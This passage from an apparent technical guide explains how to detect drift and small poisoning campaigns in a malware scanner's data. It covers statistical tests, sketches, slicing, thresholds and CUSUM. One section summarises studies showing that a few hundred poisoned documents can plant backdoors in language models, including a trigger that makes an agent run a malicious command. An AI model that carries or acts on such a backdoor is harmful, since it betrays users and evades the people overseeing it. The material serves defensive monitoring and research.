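In the signature example, the best possible classifier reaches 0.75, but a basic logistic regression stays at 0.5 because it adds up each feature's effect separately and neither feature helps on its own. The test therefore finds only differences that the chosen classifier can learn. It can also find differences that don't matter, such as a build date or scanner version number that identifies the window perfectly, so the analyst should leave such fields out. Near-copies of a file should all go into the same part, training or test, because otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising copies.

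Small campaigns are hard to detect with either method. Suppose that 2% of the current window, or 20,000 files, comes from a new campaign and the rest is unchanged. The AUC can reach only 0.51, even if the classifier recognises every file in the campaign. MMD² is 1/2,500 of what it would be if the whole window came from the campaign. The classifier has one practical advantage, because an analyst can start with the files it scores highest.

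### Thousands of features

Real systems usually have more than four categories or two features. *LAMDA* began with 9,690,482 distinct tokens from Android apps, such as permissions, function calls and web addresses, each recorded as present or absent. It dropped the nearly constant ones, which left 4,561. Its variance threshold of 0.001 removes any token that occurs in fewer than about one app in a thousand. At the invented scanner, the same rule would remove a trait present in 500 files a week, and many campaigns are probably that small when they begin.

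LAMDA also drew its list of tokens from all its years at once. An operator can't see next year's tokens, so any new ones will be missing from the list. *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Zhang, 2024) found that, for Windows and Android malware, new features had little effect on detection compared with changed values in existing features. That supports keeping a fixed list between retrainings, but counting the unlisted tokens in each file takes almost no computation and may reveal a new tool early.

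With many features, the simplest method is to compute one distance per feature and then combine them. The 2026 study of rule-based classifiers averages KS and Wasserstein distances over all features. An average summarizes broad changes fairly well, but it hides changes in a few features. If 10 of 4,561 tokens change their share by 50 percentage points, the average change is about 0.1 points. Ranking the features by how much they changed would put those 10 at the top.

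Another approach reduces each file to one number before comparing windows. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, use the classifier's confidence in its prediction and compare the distributions from the two windows with a KS test or a t-test. In one experiment, they trained a classifier of handwritten digits without the digit 3, then mixed in growing numbers of 3s. The t-test detected the drift only after the share of 3s had grown. With photographs of objects, detection began when 7% of the images came from a class absent from the training data.

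Confidence is convenient to monitor because it needs neither labels nor input features, but it is weak against evasion. Malware that the model confidently classifies as benign scores like a very large group of other files, so the distribution of scores may barely change. Confidence also changes whenever the operator retrains the model, so it needs to be measured with an old model that stays fixed.

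Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested two other summaries. The first uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that holds most of the older data, and divides the number of files outside that region by the number inside. The second clusters the files in consecutive batches and tracks how compact and well separated the clusters are. They retrained malware classifiers whenever one of these statistics, or MMD, signalled drift. On recorded data, across 20 combinations of malware families and four types of classifier, all three methods were about as accurate as retraining at regular intervals and required fewer retrainings. The one-class method generally did best.

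### The 2012 study of three families

Singh and colleagues faced the problem of too many features in 2012, in what they believed was the first work to track concept drift in malware. An antivirus company gave them over 3,500 samples, with build dates from 2003 to 2009, from three families: Agent (a group of trojans), Hupigon and Pcclient (both of which open a back door into the victim's computer). The samples came already unpacked, without the outer layer that malware authors most often change.

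Singh and colleagues described each program in two ways. The first counted pairs of adjacent bytes, of which 65,536 are possible. The second used the names of consecutive machine instructions, taken in pairs, and gave less weight to pairs that occur in many programs. The Hupigon samples contained 188,469 different instruction pairs. Even after the researchers discarded those found in 10 or fewer samples, 88,966 were left.

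To avoid tracking each one, they picked an early sample at random and measured its cosine similarity to every later sample. Cosine similarity, cos(A,B) = A·B / (|A||B|), is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they share no features. If a family drifts steadily, similarity to the early sample should fall over time. They checked this on versions of Agobot, a program to which other researchers had added one function after another, and similarity did fall.

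Among the real families, Hupigon and Pcclient showed hardly any decline in byte similarity. Agent showed separate bands, the largest at similarities of about 0.73 and 0.98, which at first looked like sudden drift. But 795 of the Agent samples had exactly the same build time, 5:34:49 on 25 December 2008. Another 505 shared a second build time and 248 shared a third, and together the three groups make up about four-fifths of the family. Singh and colleagues concluded that somebody had packed a few programs repeatedly and that unpacking had produced slightly different copies of each, so the apparent drift came mostly from copies of three programs.

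The instruction pairs in every family formed several flat bands that ran through the whole period. A second early sample gave almost identical results.

Singh and colleagues also tracked two "metafeatures", which are single numbers that summarise many features. For the first, they took the instruction pair found in the most samples of each family and measured its frequency within each sample. For the second, they counted the different instruction pairs in each sample. This count stayed mostly between 4,000 and 5,000 for Agent and near 2,500 for Pcclient, while Hupigon had one group near 5,000 and another near 20,000. Neither metafeature showed much drift.

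Finally, they trained classifiers on older samples and on newer ones, and compared their accuracy on the same test set. They kept all samples with the same build time in one training set so copies could not appear in both. In seven of the eight comparisons, accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. The exception was IB3, which scored 70.8% with the older data and 44.9% with the newer when the task was only to separate malware from benign files. The benign files were all Windows XP system libraries, which are probably easy to tell from trojans, so the other classifiers may have stayed accurate even if the data had drifted.

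Singh and colleagues warn against reading their result as evidence that most malware drifts little, because they studied only three families and only static features, and they suspected that unpacking had left marks on the files. *On temporal population drift in malware families*, by Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, reports the same flat bands in six families and offers three possible explanations: subfamilies that evolve separately, very slow drift, or traces left by different packers.

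Similarity to one sample can also stay constant while the programs change completely. Suppose an early program has features (1,1), a later one has (1,0) and a still later one has (0,1). Both later programs have a similarity of 0.71 to the first, but a similarity of 0 to each other. Comparing new files with several early samples and with last month's files reduces the risk of missing such a change.

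### What larger datasets show

LAMDA covers over a million Android apps and 1,380 malware families from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. Drift is obvious at this scale. A standard classifier trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 had an F1 score of 0.975 on held-out months from those years. Its average score fell to 0.59 for 2016 and 2017, when it missed half the malware, and to 0.47 for 2018 to 2025.

LAMDA also repeats the within-family comparison on the 100 largest families. It sorts each family's samples by date, divides them into ten equal parts, and compares the features of neighbouring parts by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both parts divided by the number in either. Results varied widely between families. Only ten families were present every year up to 2024. Six of them, including Airpush and Plankton, changed little from year to year, while three others fluctuated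 sharply, especially around 2017 and 2018.

So the 2012 finding still holds for some families, and it is compatible with heavy drift overall. A population can change because its families change or because new families replace old ones. LAMDA contains a growing number of new families and over 150,000 malicious apps that belong to no known family. An operator who tracks only a few established families would miss much of this turnover.

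The size of a divergence over many features depends on whether the analyst adds or averages the values for each feature. In LAMDA, the Jeffreys divergence between years reaches 7.0, for 2014 against 2025. That is far above the banking cut-off of 0.25, but if it is a total over 4,561 features, the average is only 0.0015 per feature.

A larger distance also doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. In LAMDA, divergence grows with the gap between years, yet the classifier did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018. Its F1 score dropped sharply in 2017 and 2024, two of the years for which LAMDA is short of malware. A lower share of malware reduces F1 even when detection is unchanged, so the dataset's make-up may explain part of those drops.

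LAMDA attributes the classifier's consistently low false positive rate to the steadier behaviour of benign software. *McNdroid* (2026), another long-term Android dataset, measured each class's Jeffreys divergence from 2013 and found stronger drift among benign apps than among malware. These results can both be right, because benign apps may change a great deal without coming to resemble malware. McNdroid also found that static features drifted least, features recorded while an app runs drifted moderately, and features describing the structure of its code as a graph drifted most. This is some reason to doubt that deeper features are always steadier.

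*EMBER2024* covers a shorter period in more detail, with 3.2 million files from 64 consecutive weeks. Its classifier, trained on the first 52 weeks, caught 94.5% of malware in the last 12 weeks at a false positive rate of 1%. The area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997. This fell to 0.90 for malware from 75 families absent from the training data, and to 0.57 for malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. The last two scores exaggerate the difference, because those tests had far fewer malicious files for the same number of benign ones, which by itself lowers the area.

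The new families accounted for 2,709 files, or 0.9% of the malware in the test period. A classifier that distinguished all of them from older malware would raise the AUC of a two-sample test on malicious files by less than 0.005. EMBER2024 also includes a fixed number of malicious and benign files of each type every week, so its label shares and file counts are constant, unlike those in an operator's own data.

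Researchers who want to repeat the 2012 study on unpacked code now have far more data. *FARM* (2026) describes BenchMFC, a collection of over 223,000 unpacked samples from 526 families, gathered between 2012 and 2022.

### Matching statistics to changes

| Data | Suspected change | Suitable statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | A flood, or a broken data feed | Counts and missing rates | A new mix with the same total |
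| Labels | More malware, or slower vendors | Malicious share at two label ages | Malware that changes form but not volume |
| Categories, such as file type | A shift in the overall mix | Total variation | The doubling of a small category |
| Categories, such as packer | Growth of a rare category | Relative change, with a minimum count | Growth spread over many categories |
| Categories that come and go | A new tool, or an abandoned one | Jensen–Shannon divergence and a count of unlisted values | A tool with very few files |
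| Numerical feature | Many values move | KS statistic | How far they move |
| Numerical feature | A few values move a long way | Wasserstein distance and high quantiles | Small movements, when extreme values dominate |
| Several features together | A new link between features | Classifier two-sample test or MMD | A campaign with a small share of files |
| Thousands of yes-or-no features | A few features change sharply | Ranked list of differences in share | New combinations of familiar features |
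| Thousands of features | Broad movement | Average distance, metafeatures or share of outliers | A replacement that leaves the summary the same |

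## Compute over the whole dataset, and know what totals hide

Computing any of these statistics on a random sample instead of on every file saves work and is often accurate enough, but it is a poor way to look for a small campaign.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose a string normally appears in 20 of the invented scanner's 1,000,000 weekly files, and a new campaign raises this to 200. A full count shows a tenfold rise. A random sample of 10,000 files would contain two of the 200 on average, but each has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13.4%.

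Finding two of them in the sample is also weak evidence of a change. In an ordinary week, when only 20 files have the string, the sample will contain at least two of them 1.7% of the time. An operator who tracks 1,000 equally rare strings would therefore see about 17 of them appear in two or more sampled files every week by chance. In the full data, a count that averages 20 usually varies by four or five files if arrivals are independent, so a rise to 200 is unmistakable.

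The estimate improves slowly as the sample grows. To estimate the 200 with a standard error of 10%, the operator would have to sample a third of all files, so it might as well count them all.

A sample is enough to detect a broad shift in a common feature. When malware authors dropped the packer in the earlier example, packed files fell from 29,500 to 14,500. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 295 before the change and 145 after it, and chance moves each figure by less than 20. Sampling is also the only option for measurements that are impractical to make on every file, such as expert review. The operator can then sample small sources more heavily and weight the results to correct for it.

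### Counting everything in one pass

Full-data statistics don't require the whole dataset in memory. A program can read each record once, update some running totals and move on. For every hour and source, it keeps the number of files n, the sum S and the sum of squares Q of each numerical feature, and a histogram. The mean is S/n and the variance is Q/n − (S/n)². (For large values such as sizes in bytes, that subtraction loses precision, so careful software tracks squared deviations from a running mean.)

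These totals can be added together. If one source sends 100 files averaging 2 MB and another sends 300 averaging 6 MB, the sums are 200 and 1,800 MB, and the combined mean is 2,000/400, or 5 MB. Averaging the two means would wrongly give 4 MB. The operator can add up hourly totals to cover a day, a week or a customer's whole history, and can subtract an hour when a data feed was broken.

The counts take little storage. With 200 sources, 168 hours in a week and 4,561 yes-or-no features (the number in LAMDA), the scanner needs about 153 million of them a week, or 0.6 GB at four bytes each.

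Some statistics can't be added up this way. If a file arrives in two different hours, adding the hourly counts of distinct files counts it twice. A sketch, a small summary that gives approximate answers, solves this problem. HyperLogLog, a sketch for counting distinct items, turns each item into a random-looking string of bits and records the longest runs of leading zeros. Long runs are rare, so their length indicates how many different items have arrived, and a repeated item changes nothing. To merge two sketches, the program keeps the larger value in each position. A 1.5 kB sketch can count more than a billion distinct items with a typical error of 2%.

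Medians and other quantiles can't be added across parts of a dataset either. One common kind of quantile sketch stores values until its buffer is full, sorts them, throws away every second one and doubles the weight of the rest. Its error is in rank, so if the error is one percentage point, a query for the 99.5th percentile could return anything from the 98.5th percentile to the maximum. That range is too wide to spot a few padded files. For file sizes, a histogram in which each band's upper limit is 5% higher than the last may be better. About 280 bands cover everything from 1 kB to 1 GB, the counts add exactly, and any quantile in that range is correct to within 5% of its value.

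### Counting rare strings with a count-min sketch

LAMDA started with 9.7 million different tokens, and an operator may want to count all of them for each source. A count-min sketch estimates these counts in a fixed-size table of d rows and w columns. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every token to one of the columns. When a token arrives, the program adds one to that token's counter in every row. To look up a count, it takes the smallest of the token's d counters. Other tokens that share a counter can only raise it, so the estimate is never too low.

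The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and sets

w = 2.718/ε and d = ln(1/δ), both rounded up.

If N is the total number of strings counted, the estimate exceeds the true count by more than εN with probability at most δ.

If ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.01, the table needs about 272,000 columns and five rows, which take 5.4 MB. If the scanner counts one string per file, N is 1,000,000 and the overcount is at most 10 with 99% probability. The campaign's 200 files would then show up as 200 to 210, and last week's 20 as 20 to 30, so the measured rise would still be at least sixfold.

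N is the number of strings, not files. If the scanner extracts 50 strings from every file, N is 50 million and the possible overcount grows to 500, enough to hide the campaign. Reducing it to 10 again requires 50 times as many columns, or 272 MB.

A count-min sketch also cannot list the strings it has counted, so the operator has to supply the ones to look up. Its error guarantee assumes that the choice of strings doesn't depend on the hash functions. An attacker who knew the hash functions could submit harmless files full of strings that share counters with the string planned for a campaign. This would inflate that string's earlier count and make the later rise look small. The operator should therefore choose the hash functions at random and keep them secret, but use the same ones in both windows.

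At a million files a week, an exact count of every string may well fit in memory, and it is preferable if it does.

### A cheaper MMD

Exact maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes about two trillion pairwise comparisons for two windows of a million files each, and doubling the number of files quadruples the comparisons.

The usual replacement turns each file x into a list of D numbers whose products approximate the kernel:

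zⱼ(x) = √(2/D) × cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here the wⱼ are random directions and the bⱼ random offsets. For the kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), each component of wⱼ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/σ, and bⱼ is uniform between 0 and 2π. Then k(a,b) is approximately z(a)·z(b), and averaging over all pairs gives

MMD² ≈ ‖mean of z over current files − mean of z over reference files‖²

The program only needs the sum of z for each window, which it can accumulate in one pass and merge by addition. With D = 1,000, processing two million files means computing two billion cosines instead of making two trillion comparisons. The approximation error shrinks roughly as 1/√D, so halving it takes four times as many numbers per file.

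This makes MMD practical to compute on the full data but no better at finding small campaigns. MMD² shrinks with the square of a campaign's share of the data. For 180 files in a million, that square is about 0.00000003, so the approximation error would hide the campaign completely.

### A production system

Google has a system that checks its training data with full-data statistics of this kind. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) report in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that hundreds of the company's product teams use it to monitor several petabytes of production data a day. One difficulty, they write, is that a machine learning pipeline can keep running when its data takes an unexpected form, so a data error may not stop it.

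Colyer's *Data validation for machine learning* (2019), a summary of that paper, describes a system with three parts. A data analyzer computes statistics on each new batch. A data validator checks them against a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. A model unit tester runs the training code on artificial data that fits the schema, to find assumptions in the code that the schema doesn't guarantee.

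Google has released the software as TensorFlow Data Validation, whose schema can include limits on drift (TensorFlow, 2018). The software compares the statistics of successive versions of the training data and reports an anomaly when a change exceeds a limit. It can also compare the training data with the data the deployed model receives. In one of TensorFlow's examples, the second day has half as many records as the first, so the analyst switches the chart from counts to percentages to compare the shapes of the two distributions. For a scanner under attack, the drop in records might matter more than any difference in shape.

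These checks work well against broken feeds and software errors, which tend to affect many records at once. They are weaker against an attacker, because any limit on drift has to leave room for ordinary change. If the limit on a string's share is one percentage point, the number of files containing it can grow by 10,000 a week without triggering an alert.

Tightening every limit causes false alarms. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, consider schema checks necessary but not sufficient, and they found that earlier drift detection methods raised too many false alarms. In a case study at a large technology company, their method's precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

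### How far a total can move

An attacker who replaces a fraction e of the N files in a window can move total variation, or the mean of a feature scaled from 0 to 1, by at most e. Each replacement takes a file out of one category and puts one into another, which adds at most 2/N to the sum of absolute differences between the shares. Total variation is half that sum, so each replacement moves it by at most 1/N. Each replacement also changes the feature's sum by at most 1, and therefore its mean by at most 1/N.

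The KS statistic has the same limit, but an unscaled feature does not, which is why a few heavily padded files could shift mean file size by several megabytes.

In the campaign above, 180 extra files replace others, so e is 0.00018. If all 180 are packed, the packed share at the scanner rises from 2.950% to at most 2.968%. Chance alone moves that share by about 0.017 percentage points from week to week, so no threshold on it can reliably detect this campaign.

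The full count of the string did detect it, because the bound limits absolute change, not relative change. An extra 180 files is a tenfold increase for a string that normally appears in 20 files, but an increase of less than 1% for a trait that normally appears in 29,500.

In experiments on simulated drift, Ackerman and colleagues first detected drift with a broad statistic when e, the share of unfamiliar photographs, reached 7%. They counted drift as detected if at least half of the simulated runs raised an alarm, so up to half could still miss it. At the invented scanner, 7% is 70,000 files, more than all the malware it receives in a week.

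A model's overall quality is also a total, and an operator who watches only that will find small attacks hard to see. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a fraction ε was poisoned, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, the damage generally grows as ε², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their own runs, the damage also shrank with ε, but it followed a fractional power that varied with model size and training time, so the square law is not a reliable guide to real models. They used more poison than most attacks would, and did not measure whether an attacker could control the model.

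### What slices recover

A slice is a subset of the data defined by a recorded attribute, such as source, file type or customer. If all the replaced files fall in a slice that holds a fraction s of the data, they make up e/s of that slice.

Suppose the campaign's 180 packed files all come from one source that sends 2,000 files a week, so s is 0.002. That source normally sends 59 packed files and now sends 239. Its packed share rises 9 percentage points, from 2.95% to 11.95%, while the overall share rises 0.018 percentage points.

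Slices are noisier than totals because they contain fewer files. The standard error of a share p among n files is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.017 points for the whole week and 0.38 points for this source. The change is about one standard error in the total and 24 in the slice. In general, when a change is confined to a slice containing a fraction s of the files, measuring that slice alone multiplies the signal by 1/s and the noise by 1/√s. This improves detection by a factor of 1/√s, or about 22 here.

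Slicing the data the wrong way makes detection worse. If the attacker spreads the 180 files evenly over 500 sources of equal size, each source receives about a third of a file on average, and checking sources one at a time is 22 times less sensitive than checking the total. The operator may have to slice by something the attacker cannot vary as freely. For example, variants of one program that come from hundreds of accounts may still form a single group of near-copies.

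Crossing attributes produces very small slices. With 500 sources, 10 file types and four size bands, a million files are split among 20,000 combinations, an average of 50 files each. At that size, the standard error of the packed share is 2.4 percentage points, almost as large as the share itself. Setting a minimum slice size and pooling smaller slices into an "other" group avoids most of this problem, provided that somebody still checks the pool.

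The number of comparisons grows too. An operator who tracks 100 features in each of 500 sources every week makes 50,000 comparisons a week. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator will get about 500 false alarms a week, and so needs stricter thresholds to correct for the number of comparisons.

Computing slices takes little compute if the program already stores its totals by hour and source. But the program can only regroup the data by attributes it recorded at the time. To slice by a new attribute, such as a newly discovered packer, the operator has to go back to the stored files.

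### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

A model can learn a lot from data that barely changes the dataset's totals. The clearest evidence comes from research on backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In half of the runs, the models trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so larger models saw proportionally more text. The other runs used only the two smallest model sizes, with either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each training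 set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

By the bound above, this poison could move total variation over tokens by at most 0.0000016, which is too small to trigger an alarm on any corpus-wide total. A 1% random sample of the documents would contain two or three of the 250 poisoned documents on average, and would miss all of them 8% of the time. A full count could find a phrase that they share, but in a large body of web text, many new phrases appear 250 times for harmless reasons.

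Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning is closer to what an operator does when repeatedly retraining a jailbreak detector, and the result suggests that adding clean data may not dilute the poison. However, the figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for a malware scanner, which is a different kind of model with a different task.

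Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers choose their documents before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. That advantage is smaller in a retraining loop, where an attacker can inspect each new model and try again the following week.

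Research in 2026 suggests that harder behaviours need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run a malicious command when it met a trigger. They poisoned only the first stage of training and then trained the models further on clean data, as a developer would. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. These are single runs with one type of trigger:

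| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

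The attack never succeeded in any of the five runs with 250 documents, which covered three model sizes and two types of trigger. The same 50,000 documents worked far better in the smaller training set, which might mean that the share of poison matters for this behaviour. But chance differences between runs are large. Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.1% gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%, and the table shows the highest. With the other type of trigger, the average at 0.1% was 92.7%.

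Even poisoning 0.1% of the data is hard to detect through monitoring. It can change a category's share by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it had no noticeable effect on the models' ordinary performance. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

Follow-up studies found different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after clean training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The poison in that study made models favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The two teams measured different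 behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, so both results could be right.

Graf and colleagues also simulated what happens to poisoned web comments on the way into a training set. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, only 5.5% passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Pages with ordinary comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters were not detecting the poison. At the 5.5% rate, 250 poisoned pages in the final training set would correspond to about 4,500 before filtering. An operator who computes statistics before filtering as well as after therefore has about 18 times as many poisoned pages to find in the unfiltered data, although they are mixed with much more data.

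## Decide when a difference is an alarm

Any two weeks of real data differ, so an operator needs a rule for which differences to investigate. The usual choice, a significance test, works badly on a full dataset because with a million files in each window, almost every difference is statistically significant.

### Significance and size

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, if both windows came from the same distribution. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. For the KS statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, that happens above a critical value of about

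1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the numbers of items in the two windows. With 10,000 files in each window the critical value is 0.019, and with 1,000,000 it is 0.0019.

Suppose a software company releases a large new installer, and 3,000 customers send it to the invented scanner in place of smaller files. The KS statistic for file size is about 0.003 and the p-value is about 1 in 4,000, but nobody needs to act on the change. With a sample of 10,000 files from each week, the same change would be far from significant.

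The formula also assumes that files are independent, but they often arrive in batches. With independent files, the scanner's packed share varies by chance by about 0.017 percentage points. If files came in groups of 50 near-copies, either all packed or all unpacked, it would vary by 0.12 points, and the test would flag ordinary weeks.

### Thresholds from past weeks

It is better to base the threshold on how much the statistic varied in past weeks when nothing was wrong, and on the smallest change worth acting on. Suppose the packed share's week-to-week changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the operator wants to detect any change of 0.5 points (5,000 files). If ordinary changes follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.3 points will raise a false alarm in one week out of 370 and catch a real change of 0.5 points 98% of the time.

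If a change of only 0.2 points mattered, the same threshold would catch it 16% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch it 84% of the time but raise a false alarm in about one ordinary week in three. No threshold on this statistic can detect such a change reliably while keeping false alarms rare, so the operator has to look at a narrower slice of the data or combine evidence from several weeks.

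Real variation often has more extreme values than a normal distribution, so an operator may prefer to set the threshold directly from past values. But even if the threshold is the largest change in the past 52 weeks, the operator should expect about one false alarm in the coming year if it resembles the last.

The history may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose an attacker raised five of the 52 past changes by 2 points. The standard deviation would grow from 0.1 to 0.6 points, and a threshold of three standard deviations would grow from 0.3 to 1.8 points. A few extreme weeks have little effect on the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplied by 1.486, it matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Three times this scaled value would give a threshold of about 0.34 points here.

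A third method is to replay harmless data through the whole detector. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) does this for monitors that track the scores of safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts to a language model. Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts through each monitor, recorded the largest KS statistic in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. Each maximum covers a whole stream, so the threshold accounts for repeated testing and for the overlap between successive windows. But the threshold is noisy because it depends on the two or three largest of the 50 values.

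### Two thousand features at once

An operator who tests 2,000 features every week at the 5% level will get about 100 false alarms a week, or 5,200 a year, even if nothing ever changes.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 2,000 features tested each week, each test runs at 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025, and the chance of any false alarm in a week is at most 5%. To keep that chance to 5% over a whole year, the operator would divide by all 104,000 tests. If the features' changes are roughly normal, the threshold rises from 2.0 standard deviations with no correction to 4.2 with the weekly correction and 5.0 with the yearly one. Higher thresholds also miss more real changes. When a feature really moves by three standard deviations, its test detects the change 85% of the time without correction and 11% of the time with the weekly one.

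An operator with people to check a short list can accept a few false alarms on it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. To hold it to 10%, the operator sorts the 2,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.10 × k/2,000. The largest k that passes marks the end of the list, and every feature up to that point raises an alarm. Suppose the smallest p-values are these, and no later one passes:

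| Rank k | p-value | Cut-off | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.00015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00019 | 0.00020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.00025 | No |

The operator gets four alarms, where the weekly Bonferroni correction would have given one. In a week when nothing has changed, however, every alarm is false, so this setting still allows a false alarm in about one such week in ten. The list also grows when ordinary change is widespread. If a big software release changes 500 features, about 40 unchanged ones will also appear on the list.

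Both corrections behave differently when features are correlated, as they usually are. Suppose the 2,000 features consist of 100 groups of 20 that are almost copies of each other. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds, but the correction is much too strict because there are effectively only about 100 tests. Without any correction, the average stays at 100 false alarms a week, but they come in clumps of 20, so there may be 40 one week and 180 another. Merging near-duplicate features before testing helps with both problems.

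Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. To guarantee that control under any correlation, the operator has to divide the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/2,000, or about 8.2. Leong describes a similar choice between Bonferroni and the Šidák correction, which sets each test's level at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) for k tests and needs an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. With 2,000 tests, Šidák allows a level of 0.0000256 instead of 0.0000250, a difference that hardly justifies the assumption.

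Weekly comparisons are also correlated. If the operator compares every new week with the same reference week, and that week was unusual, the same false alarm will recur week after week. If each week serves as the reference for the next, one unusual week causes two alarms, one when the value jumps and one when it returns to normal. An operator who counts these alarms as separate evidence will overestimate how much has changed.

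### Looking again every week

An ordinary significance test also assumes that the analyst fixes the amount of data in advance and tests it only once. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the test's guarantee fails if the analyst examines the data before all of it has been collected. A monitoring system runs a test every week, and after 52 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%, even with a single feature.

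Sequential methods are designed for repeated testing. They can also add up evidence from many weeks and so detect a persistent change too small to cross a threshold in any one week.

**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far values lie above normal. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which this week's value exceeds its past average. Then

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + z − k)

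and the operator raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each week pulls the total back towards zero, so chance deviations do not pile up. In the run below, the malicious share at first-day label age has a past average of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Week | Malicious share | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
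| 2 | 4.9% | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5.3% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5.4% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 5.3% | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes in week 8. No week was more than two standard deviations above average, so a weekly threshold of three would have stayed silent throughout. (To detect falls as well, the operator runs a second total with the sign of z reversed.)

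If the weekly values are independent and normally distributed, these settings give one false alarm about every 336 weeks and detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about eight weeks on average. Raising h to 5 increases the time between false alarms to roughly 930 weeks and the detection time to about ten. An operator who ran the h = 4 version on 2,000 features would still get about six false alarms a week, so CUSUM still needs a correction for many tests.

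CUSUM assumes that the operator knows the normal average and standard deviation. Any error in the average is added to the total every week. Choosing k also means guessing the size of the change, because z − 0.5 is exactly the evidence (the log-likelihood ratio) for a one-standard-deviation rise in normally distributed data. Ackerman and colleagues consider it a weakness that CUSUM requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. They used change-point tests instead, which can split the data so far into "before" and "after" at different points and compare the two parts with an ordinary statistic such as KS. Their thresholds keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step, given that none has occurred yet. If that chance is 1% a week, the operator would wait 100 weeks on average for a false alarm. The best split also gives an estimate of when the change began, which narrows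 the search for its cause.

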